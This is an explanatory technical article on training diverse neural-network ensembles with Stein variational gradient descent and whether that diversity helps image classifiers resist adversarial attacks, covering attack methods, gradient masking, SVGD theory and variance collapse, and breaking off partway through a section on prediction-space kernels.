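# Stein variational gradient descent for diverse model ensembles, and whether diversity improves adversarial robustness

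## Ensembles, adversarial examples and attacks by repeated query

An image classifier scores a picture for each class on a fixed list and labels it with the highest-scoring class. It is now almost always a neural network. An ensemble combines several such networks, trained for the same task, by averaging their outputs or taking a vote. Ensembles usually make fewer mistakes than their members do alone, provided the members don't all make the same mistakes, so researchers have developed many ways to make members differ. One of them is Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which trains several networks together and pushes them apart during training.

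Some researchers hope that these differences will also protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. They reason that an alteration that fools one member may not fool a member that works differently. This is hard to test because the result depends on what the attacker knows, how many tries the attacker gets, and what the experimenter counts as success. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes.

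### What counts as an adversarial example

Treat an image $x$ as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel, and let $y$ be its correct class. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, define an adversarial example as an image $\hat{x}$ that satisfies three conditions:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x} - x\|_p \leq \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x} \in [0,1]^d$$

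Here $f_k$ is the score for class $k$. So the classifier must get the new image wrong, the new image must stay close to the old one, and it must still be a valid image. Without the closeness condition the problem would be trivial, since anyone can fool a cat detector by swapping the cat for a bus. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit, and $p$ says how to measure it:

- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value.
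- $\ell_2$ is the straight-line distance between the images: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- $\ell_0$ is the number of values that change, however large each change is.

A common limit for CIFAR-10 is $\ell_\infty \leq 8/255$, which lets the attacker alter all 3,072 values in the image, but each by no more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An $\ell_0$ attacker instead can change a few pixels by any amount. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

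### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the network's weights. That makes it possible to compute the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the network's error rises as each pixel value changes. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

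$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each step moves every value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ clips the result back inside the limit. The attacker repeats this tens or thousands of times.

A transfer attack needs no access to the target's weights, because the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute network and then uses it on the target. Its success depends heavily on the target. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) report that the success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks dropped from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence from 2020. They also found that using robust substitutes raised success rates against robust targets by an average of 6.49 percentage points. A defender who tests only with ordinary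 substitutes can therefore overestimate a model's robustness.

Query-based attacks send inputs to the target model itself and use its outputs to guide the attack. In score-based attacks, the attacker sees the class scores, while in decision-based attacks, the attacker sees only the predicted label. A decision-based attack typically starts from a heavily distorted image that the target already misclassifies, then reduces the distortion while keeping the label wrong.

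Attackers need far fewer queries when they can see a model's scores as well as its labels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet network and needed a median of 11,550 queries with scores, against 2.7 million with labels only. They cite a commercial image service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the score-based attack would cost about $22 and the label-only attack about $6,500. Attacks have since come to need fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that powerful score-based attacks can succeed within dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks, which use only labels, take thousands.

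### Attacking without a gradient

A score-based attacker can't compute a gradient but can still measure whether a change to the input helped. A convenient measure is the margin $f(x)$, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The predicted label changes once $f(x)$ drops below zero.

The obvious approach is to nudge one value at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the slope for value $i$ by trying a small step $h$ in both directions:

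$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ picks out that one value. This costs two queries per value. A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 values, so a single full gradient takes 24,576 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues got around this by updating only a few values at a time. Ilyas and colleagues nudged every value at once, in random directions. The version of that estimator in Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, is

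$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and $\mu$ is a small step size. One estimate takes $m+1$ queries, however many pixels the image has.

For example, suppose an image has only two pixels and a margin of 0.500. The attacker sets $\mu = 0.01$ and draws $u = (1, -2)$, then raises the first pixel by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.02. The target's new scores give a margin of 0.496. The attacker divides the change of −0.004 by 0.01 to get −0.4, then multiplies by $u$ to get an estimated gradient of (−0.4, 0.8). To shrink the margin, the attacker moves in the opposite direction, raising the first pixel and lowering the second.

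That estimate is crude. If the true slopes were −0.3 and 0.05, the attacker would see exactly these numbers and overstate the second slope sixteenfold. But both signs are right, and Chen and colleagues point out that an attack often needs little more than the signs. Using more directions improves the estimate, but each requires another query. The estimate is also sensitive to measurement error because the attacker divides by $\mu$, so an error of 0.002 in one measured margin shifts the slope along that direction by 0.2. Some defenders therefore return scores that vary from query to query, and attackers respond by averaging repeated answers.

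Random search does away with slopes altogether. The attacker proposes a random change $\delta_t$, queries the result, and keeps the change only if the margin fell:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + \delta_t & \text{if } f(x_t + \delta_t) < f(x_t) \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with the same clipping as before to stay inside the limit. Suppose the margin starts at 0.50. A first proposal brings it to 0.47, so the attacker keeps it. A second gives 0.49, which is worse than 0.47, so the attacker throws it away and tries again from the 0.47 image.

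Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the standard example of an attack by repeated query. Its $\ell_\infty$ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers the pixel values by the full $\epsilon$. Each later proposal picks a square at a random position and resets each colour channel inside it to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ from the original. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. The method never uses a gradient, so hiding the gradient does not stop it, and it beat white-box attacks in some of the paper's benchmark tests.

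### Averaging, voting and drawing at random

Now put several networks behind the same interface. Suppose three members look at one picture and give these scores:

| Member | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

If the operator averages the outputs, the answer is cat, because A is so confident. If each member casts one vote, the answer is dog, two to one. If the operator answers each query with one randomly chosen member, the answer is dog two times out of three and cat otherwise. This last method is called random model selection. Strictly speaking, it uses a model set rather than an ensemble, because it doesn't combine the outputs.

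An ensemble that averages its members is one fixed function whose gradient is the average of the members' gradients, so every attack above applies to it unchanged. If the ensemble votes and reveals only the winner, an outside attacker has to fall back on decision-based methods. With random selection, the same image can get different scores when it is sent twice, which disrupts the comparisons in both finite differences and random search. Dashtbani and colleagues object that an ensemble needs more storage and computation as the number of models grows. Random selection still has to store every member, but runs only one per query.

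Bayesian statistics offers a reason to keep several networks. The prior $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over weights before seeing any data. After seeing training data $D$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, $p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$, which favours weights that fit the data well. In a large network, many quite different weight settings fit the data about equally well, so the posterior spreads over many possible networks. The Bayesian prediction averages over all of them, weighted by their posterior probability. This average can't be computed exactly for a modern network, so in practice people average over a few members that stand in for the posterior, and SVGD is one way to choose them. A good approximation to the posterior captures uncertainty about the weights, but Bayes' rule doesn't account for an attacker, so any claim that the ensemble also resists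 deliberate attack needs separate evidence.

### Different in what sense?

"Diverse" can refer to the members' weights, their predictions or their gradients, and none of these guarantees the others. Predictive diversity means that members give different outputs on the same input. If two members score a picture of a cat (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) for cat, dog and fox, they have predictive diversity even though both would vote for cat. Their average is (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), so cat leads the next-highest class by a margin of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for each member alone. An attacker therefore has a slightly larger margin to overcome, at least at the starting point.

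Weight diversity is a difference between the members' parameters. It can easily be useless, because networks with different weights can give the same output for every image. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes a network's weights without changing its output.

Gradient diversity means the input direction that most increases the loss differs between members. The scores above don't determine it, because a gradient depends on how the scores change at nearby inputs. Djilani and colleagues list similar gradient directions among the main explanations for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, so this kind of diversity is the most directly related to attacks.

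Even so, diversity can protect an ensemble less than one would expect. Suppose brightening pixel 1 raises only the first member's loss and brightening pixel 2 raises only the second's. Their gradients are perpendicular, and an example built against one member has no effect on the other. But an $\ell_\infty$ attacker who knows both members can brighten both pixels by the full $\epsilon$ and raise each member's loss as much as if attacking it alone. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the attacker would have to split the budget, and each member's loss would rise by about 71% as much. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker would have to choose between the members only if their gradients pointed in opposing directions.

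### Adversarial training and false robustness

The main rival to diversity as a defence is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues write it as one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part searches for the most damaging perturbation $\delta$ within the allowed set $S$, in practice by running PGD against the current network. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those attacked images. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined a much later collection, with models up to 2024, in which the most robust CIFAR-10 network reached 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on unmodified images.

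Across 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Bunzel found that accuracy on unmodified images was 7.6 points lower on average than for ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture. Any ensemble whose members were adversarially trained needs to be compared with a single adversarially trained network, because otherwise we can't tell whether the results come from the ensemble or from the training.

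Other defences only look robust because of gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A loss shaped like a staircase, for example, has zero slope almost everywhere, but its value still changes from step to step. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six completely and the seventh partially.

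They also listed five warning signs of masking: one-step attacks beat repeated ones, attacks without gradients beat white-box attacks, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss, a larger perturbation limit doesn't help the attacker, and an attack with no perturbation limit still fails on some images. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) interprets high white-box accuracy with only fair black-box accuracy as a sign of masking mixed with some real improvement. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs miss some cases of masking and so can't serve as a conclusive test.

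The stronger check is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences this way, including one based on ensemble diversity, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below what had been claimed. Almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but not a strong enough one. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because training against a weak attack leaves the network unprepared for a strong one.

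### Reading the results

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, as Djilani and colleagues strictly define it, is the share it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing this exactly is generally infeasible, so experimenters run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the model on more images.

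Attack success rate measures how often an attack succeeds rather than how often the model is right. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 450 of those. Clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 45%. Many experimenters count only the images that the model originally got right, which gives an attack success rate of 50%. Djilani and colleagues instead count every image whose label changes, so success rates from different papers may not be comparable.

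Query-based attacks also have a query budget, the maximum number of queries the attacker may make for each image. Robust accuracy after 100 queries is weak evidence of robust accuracy after 10,000. A short run can also differ from the start of a longer one. Square Attack, for example, scales its schedule of shrinking squares to the budget, so it moves on to small squares much sooner with a budget of 1,000 queries than with 10,000.

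## How Stein variational gradient descent trains a set of networks

The classic way to find a set of networks that approximates the posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. This is often slow. Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, proposed a method that needs no random walk. It starts with $n$ settings of the weights, called particles, and moves them all together by a fixed rule. The rule moves each particle towards high posterior probability and away from the others. When the particles are neural networks, the result is an ensemble.

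### Deriving the update

Write $\pi(\theta)$ for the posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$, and $q$ for the distribution that the particles currently follow. The aim is to bring $q$ close to $\pi$. Liu and Wang measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[\log q(\theta) - \log \pi(\theta)\right]$$

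Now move every particle a little, from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta\,\phi(\theta)$. Here $\eta$ is a small step size and $\phi$ is a smooth function that gives a direction of movement at every point in weight space. This changes the divergence in two ways. The particles land somewhere with a different posterior probability, so $\log \pi$ rises by about $\eta\,\phi \cdot \nabla \log \pi$. The cloud of particles also stretches or shrinks. Where $\phi$ carries neighbouring points apart, the cloud gets thinner, and $\log q$ falls by about $\eta\,\nabla\!\cdot\phi$. (The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot\phi$ adds up how fast each component of $\phi$ grows along its own axis.) Putting the two together gives the rate at which the KL divergence changes:

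$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\,\Big|_{\eta=0} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[\phi(\theta)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(\theta) + \nabla\!\cdot\phi(\theta)\right]$$

The posterior appears in the formula only through the gradient of its logarithm. The constant that makes the posterior add up to one is impractical to calculate, but it drops out of this gradient. The "Stein" in the method's name comes from Stein's identity, the fact that the expectation is zero for every well-behaved $\phi$ when $q$ equals $\pi$, so no small movement can improve the match at that point.

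The next step is to find the $\phi$ that makes the divergence fall fastest. Without a restriction, no fastest $\phi$ exists, since doubling $\phi$ doubles the rate. Liu and Wang restrict the search to functions built from a kernel $k(\theta, \theta')$, which measures how similar two weight settings are. These functions are weighted sums of "bumps" $k(\theta_i, \cdot)$, together with the limits of such sums, and they form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each function has a norm, which measures its length, and the search covers only functions whose norm is at most a fixed value.

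In such a space, the value of a function at $\theta$ equals its inner product with the bump centred on $\theta$. Applying this to the expectation above turns the whole expression into one inner product, $\langle \phi, \phi^* \rangle$, where

$$\phi^*(\cdot) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim q}\left[k(\theta', \cdot)\,\nabla\log\pi(\theta') + \nabla_{\theta'} k(\theta', \cdot)\right]$$

For a fixed length, an inner product is largest when the two vectors point the same way. So the best direction is $\phi^*$ itself, and there is no further search to run. Averaging over the $n$ particles in place of the expectation gives the SVGD update:

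$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\,k(\theta_j, \theta_i)\,\nabla\log\pi(\theta_j) + \nabla_{\theta_j} k(\theta_j, \theta_i)\,\right]$$

The first term, called the attractive term or often the driving force, moves particle $i$ uphill along a weighted mixture of all the particles' gradients, with more weight on particles similar to $i$. The second, repulsive term moves particle $i$ in the direction that makes it less similar to the others.

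### The kernel and its bandwidth

Liu and Wang used the radial basis function (RBF) kernel in all their experiments:

$$k(\theta, \theta') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\theta - \theta'\|^2}{h}\right)$$

The kernel $k(\theta_j, \theta_i)$ equals 1 for identical particles and falls towards 0 as they separate, at a rate set by the bandwidth $h$. With this kernel, particle $j$ contributes $\frac{2}{h}(\theta_i - \theta_j)\,k(\theta_j, \theta_i)$ to the repulsion on particle $i$, pushing $i$ directly away from $j$.

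The repulsion nearly vanishes if the bandwidth $h$ is far too small or far too large. If $h$ is tiny, the kernel between any two different particles is close to 0, so each particle follows only its own gradient. If $h$ is enormous, the kernel is close to 1 for every pair, so all the particles move in parallel along the same average gradient, and the factor $2/h$ makes the repulsion negligible.

The usual compromise is the median rule, $h = \mathrm{med}^2/\log n$, where $\mathrm{med}$ is the median distance between pairs of particles. At that distance the kernel equals $1/n$, so the other particles' gradients together get about as much weight as the particle's own. The program recalculates $h$ as the particles move. *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (Zhuo, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses a different version, which divides the squared distance by $2\,\mathrm{med}^2$. With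 ten particles, this makes the kernel at the median distance about 0.61 instead of 0.10, so two implementations of "SVGD with the median rule" can behave quite differently.

Kernels other than the RBF kernel can also be used. In *On the geometry of Stein variational gradient descent*, Duncan, Nüsken and Szpruch (2019) analysed which kernels make the algorithm converge well. Their analysis led them to nondifferentiable kernels with adjusted tails, and they report significant gains from these in numerical experiments.

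### One step by hand

In the simplest case, each particle is a single number and the target is a standard normal distribution. The gradient of its log density at $\theta$ is $-\theta$, which points towards zero. This example uses two particles, at 1 and 2, with $h = 1$ and a step size of 0.1. The kernel between them is $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$.

| | Particle at 1 | Particle at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient, weight 1 | −1.000 | −2.000 |
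| Other particle's gradient, weight 0.368 | −0.736 | −0.368 |
| Repulsion | −0.736 | +0.736 |
| Sum | −2.472 | −1.632 |
| Half the sum, times 0.1 | −0.124 | −0.082 |
| New position | 0.876 | 1.918 |

Both particles move towards zero, where the target is densest. Repulsion pushes the particle nearer zero forward and slows the other, so the gap between them grows from 1 to 1.042. Without the repulsion row, the particles go to 0.913 and 1.882, and the gap shrinks to 0.968.

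If the loop continues with the same bandwidth, the particles settle at about −0.63 and 0.63. Without repulsion, both would end up at zero. Even with repulsion, and in only one dimension, the particles sit too close together. Their average squared distance from zero is 0.40, compared with 1 for the target.

### The training loop

For a network, $\log \pi$ is the log-likelihood of the training labels plus the log prior, up to a constant. Its gradient comes from quantities that any deep learning library already computes. The negative log-likelihood is the usual cross-entropy loss added up over the training set, and a Gaussian prior on the weights gives the familiar weight-decay penalty. Training then goes as follows:

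1. Initialise $n$ networks with different random weights.
2. Draw a batch of training images and compute each network's gradient of $\log \pi$, scaling the batch up to stand for the whole dataset.
3. Flatten each network's weights into one long vector, compute the distance between every pair, and set the bandwidth.
4. Combine the gradients and repulsive terms using the SVGD formula.
5. Update all the networks together, then return to step 2.

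*Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) notes that step 5 works with momentum or with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

With one particle, the kernel is evaluated only between the particle and itself, where the kernel's value is 1 and its slope is 0, so the update reduces to $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla\log\pi(\theta)$. This is ordinary gradient training towards the most probable setting of the weights (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate), which means that SVGD with very few particles should still give usable networks.

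The other special case matters more for judging whether diversity helps. D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel (2021), in *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles*, take a kernel that equals $n$ when two particles are identical and 0 otherwise. All the cross terms vanish, the factor $n$ cancels the $1/n$, and each network follows its own gradient:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\nabla\log\pi(\theta_i)$$

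Without the interaction between networks, SVGD becomes a deep ensemble, meaning a set of networks trained independently from different random starts. A deep ensemble is therefore the natural baseline for any claim about SVGD's repulsion. A single network is a much weaker baseline, because an SVGD ensemble could beat it just by averaging predictions.

Liu and Wang tested SVGD on ten regression datasets, using 20 particles and networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. They compared it with another Bayesian method, probabilistic backpropagation. SVGD had the lower average test error on nine of the ten datasets, although on three of those nine the difference was smaller than the reported uncertainty. On the largest dataset, SVGD took 684 seconds and probabilistic backpropagation took 7,777. This is decent evidence that SVGD works on small networks, but the experiments didn't include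 the stronger baseline of 20 independently trained networks, which might have done just as well.

### What each member costs

Each extra member requires another forward and backward pass per batch, plus storage for its weights, gradients and optimiser state. With Adam, that is four stored numbers per weight. A network with ten million weights needs about 160 megabytes at 32-bit precision, and ten of them need 1.6 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate values stored during each pass.

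A deep ensemble requires the same total computation but can train its members one after another, or on machines that never communicate. SVGD has to train its members together, because updating any member requires the current weights and gradients of all of them. Peak memory therefore grows with $n$, and members on different processors have to exchange weights and gradients at every step.

Computing the kernel takes much less time than computing the gradients. The number of pairs grows as $n^2$, but ten networks have only 45 pairs, and computing each distance takes one pass through the weights. Liu and Wang consider the kernel computation relatively small even with several hundred particles. Running more particles in parallel also doesn't always increase the time proportionally. In their logistic regression test, which had 54 input features, 100 parallel chains of a comparable sampling method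 took only about three times as long per step as one chain. The slowdown will be much greater for a large network that already keeps a processor busy.

### What is guaranteed

The theory is cleanest with infinitely many particles, when $q$ is a smooth distribution instead of a handful of points. In that case, and with very small steps, the KL divergence falls continuously:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, \pi) = -\,\mathrm{KSD}^2(q_t \,\|\, \pi)$$

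The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) is the norm of $\phi^*$ and measures how badly the current distribution $q$ violates Stein's identity. For suitable kernels, including the RBF kernel, it is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi$.

The KL divergence starts at a finite value and can't go below zero, so the squared KSD, added up over the whole run, can't exceed that starting value. This gives a convergence rate: the average squared KSD over a run of length $T$ is at most the starting KL divided by $T$. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (Korba et al., 2020) proves a rate of this kind for the algorithm with discrete steps, assuming a smooth target and a bounded kernel.

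The argument holds only for infinitely many networks, because the KL divergence between a finite set of points and a smooth posterior is infinite. Shi and Mackey (2022), in *A Finite-Particle Convergence Rate for Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, gave the first convergence rate for a finite set. They showed that the KSD shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log\log n}$ if the target has thin enough tails and a gradient that doesn't change too abruptly.

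This rate is very slow. Starting from ten particles, you would need about 1.6 trillion to halve the error bound. The slow rate comes from the method of proof. Shi and Mackey bound how far $n$ particles stray from the infinite-particle version, and this bound grows double-exponentially with the length of the run. The bound is therefore useful only for short runs, but the infinite-particle version needs a long run to converge. Shi and Mackey suspected that a better proof would give a better rate.

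In *Improved Finite-Particle Convergence Rates for Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, Banerjee, Balasubramanian and Ghosal (2024) compared the joint distribution of all $n$ particles with that of $n$ independent draws from the target, instead of comparing the particles with the infinite-particle limit. They obtained a KSD bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as for independent draws. Using four times as many particles therefore halves the bound.

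Unfortunately, this doesn't tell us much about an ensemble of ten networks:

- The bound covers the particles' positions averaged over the whole run, while an ensemble normally keeps only the final weights.
- The bound on the squared KSD has a term proportional to the number of weights divided by $n$. For a million weights and ten members, that is 100,000 times a constant.
- The theorem requires a log posterior with three continuous derivatives, and a network with ordinary ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) has kinks.
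- A small KSD does not by itself guarantee that the particles resemble the target. Banerjee and colleagues needed an additional argument for that.

They also give a rate in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The rate is $1/n^{\alpha/d}$, where $n$ is the number of particles, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\alpha$ doesn't depend on $d$. With a million dimensions, adding particles makes practically no difference to that bound. Independent draws have the same problem.

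Work from 2026 has extended the theory without changing this conclusion. Balasubramanian, Banerjee and Korba (2026), in *Uniform-in-time Propagation-of-Chaos for Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, studied whether a finite set stays close to the infinite-particle version however long the run lasts. For general targets they obtained logarithmic or slower rates, and the rate for the KSD was again $1/\sqrt{\log\log n}$. They reached $1/\sqrt{n}$ only for certain summary statistics under special pairings of target and kernel, such as a Gaussian target with a bilinear kernel. They also report that He and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Particle Rates for Regularized Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, proved convergence in stronger measures of distance, but for a modified version of the algorithm.

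Another modification adds random noise to each update. D'Angelo and colleagues explain that the noisy version converges to the posterior with any fixed number of particles if it runs long enough, while the standard version also needs the number of particles to grow. Convergence is only guaranteed for an endless run, however, so the ten networks at the end of a normal run may not be a good sample of the posterior.

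### Why the repulsion fades

The theory behind SVGD is weak for large networks, and the experiments are discouraging. When the target distribution has many dimensions, SVGD's particles bunch together near its peaks and their spread falls well below the target's, a problem researchers call variance collapse.

Zhuo and colleagues ran SVGD with 50, 100 and 200 particles on a standard normal distribution, which should be one of the easiest targets, and increased the number of dimensions. The particles found the correct mean, but their variance was too small, and the error grew with the dimension. At the start of the run, the repulsion between particles was weaker in higher dimensions, while the driving force barely changed.

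Their explanation begins with a bound on the repulsion from an RBF kernel. For one pair of particles, no component of the repulsion can exceed

$$\frac{2}{e}\cdot\frac{\|\theta - \theta'\|_\infty}{\|\theta - \theta'\|_2^2}$$

The numerator is the largest difference in any single weight, and the denominator is the sum of the squared differences over all the weights. If two networks differ by 0.1 in every weight, the bound is 0.074 with 100 weights and 0.0000074 with a million. The bound holds for every bandwidth $h$, so tuning $h$ can't avoid it.

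As the repulsion weakens, the driving force dominates and moves the networks towards the peaks of the density. *Grassmann Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2022) describes the algorithm in this regime as effectively gradient ascent on the log density.

*Understanding the Variance Collapse of SVGD in High Dimensions* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) partly attributes the collapse to the driving force, linking it to a bias that comes from SVGD's deterministic updates. The formula for $\phi^*$ averages over the distribution $q$, but SVGD uses the same few points at every step, and each point's own gradient always enters its own average with the full weight of 1. The two accounts seem compatible to me, since in both the inward pull is too strong for the outward push.

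The balance point is easy to calculate for a standard normal target when all the particles are equally far apart, as random points roughly are in a high-dimensional space. With Liu and Wang's median rule, and omitting the common factor $1/n$, the driving force on particle $i$ is $-(1 - 1/n)\,\theta_i$ and the repulsion is $(2/h)\,\theta_i$. The two cancel when $h = 2n/(n-1)$, which puts each particle at a squared distance of $\log n$ from the centre, regardless of the number of dimensions.

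For ten particles, that means a distance of about 1.5 from the centre and 2.3 from each other. In a million dimensions, genuine draws from the target would lie about 1,000 from the centre and 1,414 from each other. Zhuo and colleagues' wider bandwidth would increase the particles' separation from 2.3 to 3.9, still far below 1,414. The particles' variance per dimension is $\log n$ divided by the number of dimensions. Ba and colleagues likewise observed in *Characterizing Particle Inference Algorithms* that SVGD's variance estimates scale inversely with dimension.

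The collapse also occurs in far fewer than a million dimensions. In *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow* (2022), SVGD with an RBF kernel gave a variance of 0.35 on a 20-dimensional normal target whose true variance is 1. *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2020) reports the same tendency after 6,000 update steps, so stopping too early doesn't explain it. *Stein transport for Bayesian inference* (2024) describes 200 particles as a relatively small number in 50 dimensions.

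Several remedies reduce the number of dimensions the kernel compares at once. The sliced method compares particles along one-dimensional directions, and it recovered the correct variance in a Gaussian test. Zhuo and colleagues split the problem into small groups of related variables, but this requires knowing which variables depend directly on which others. *Augmented Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2023) notes that identifying those groups is difficult in high dimensions.

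### Five or ten networks with millions of weights

Unlike a standard normal, a network's posterior has many separate peaks, and networks that start from different random weights usually end up in different places even when nothing pushes them apart. Ten SVGD networks can therefore still differ from one another despite variance collapse, but the repulsion may have little to do with their differences.

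The driving part of the update can be far larger than the repulsive part. As a rough example, suppose ten networks have a million weights each, initialized with a standard deviation of 0.05. The distance between any two networks is then about 71, and under Liu and Wang's median rule the repulsive part has a length of about 0.004. Suppose also that there are 50,000 training images and the gradient of the average loss has a length of 0.1. Because the posterior uses the sum of the losses, the driving part has a length of roughly 500, more than 100,000 times that of the repulsive part.

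Using the average loss instead of the sum reduces the driving part to about 0.01, which makes the two forces comparable. It also flattens the likelihood by a factor of 50,000, so the particles no longer target the original posterior. Strong repulsion between large networks requires some adjustment like this. The modified SVGD loss used for defence, for example, weights the repulsion separately. With such an adjustment, the repulsion becomes a diversity penalty whose strength the designer chooses, and the Bayesian justification no longer fully applies.

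D'Angelo and colleagues compared standard weight-kernel SVGD with a deep ensemble, which Liu and Wang's experiments had not done. They measured diversity by how much more the members disagreed on unfamiliar images than on ordinary test images. The unfamiliar images were handwritten digits for the models trained on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and house numbers for those trained on CIFAR-10.

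| | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST disagreement ratio | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 disagreement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 88.86% | 7.57 | 85.43% | 1.53 |
| SVGD, kernel on weights | 88.28% | 7.42 | 85.34% | 1.48 |

SVGD did slightly worse on all of these measures, including the diversity it is supposed to provide. Adding noise to the updates gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, noisy SVGD reached 86.72% accuracy, against 85.82% for a noisy method without repulsion, but its confidence became much less reliable. On FashionMNIST, noisy SVGD was less accurate than the method without repulsion, at 87.39% against 88.56%.

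Fading repulsion is one plausible cause. Another, which D'Angelo and colleagues emphasise, is that networks with different weights can still make similar predictions, even when the repulsion is strong. They therefore applied the kernel to the networks' predictions instead of their weights.

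## Pushing apart predictions instead of weights

Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's predictions unchanged, but it can move the weights a long way. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

$$f(x) = v_1 \max(0, w_1 x) + v_2 \max(0, w_2 x)$$

Network A has input weights (2, −1) and output weights (3, 1). Network B is A with its hidden units swapped, so it has input weights (−1, 2) and output weights (1, 3). Both networks output 6 at $x = 1$ and 1 at $x = -1$, and they agree at every other input because the swap only changes the order of a sum. But their weight vectors are $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, apart. An RBF kernel on the weights, with a bandwidth of 1, gives them a near-zero similarity of about $5 \times 10^{-12}$.

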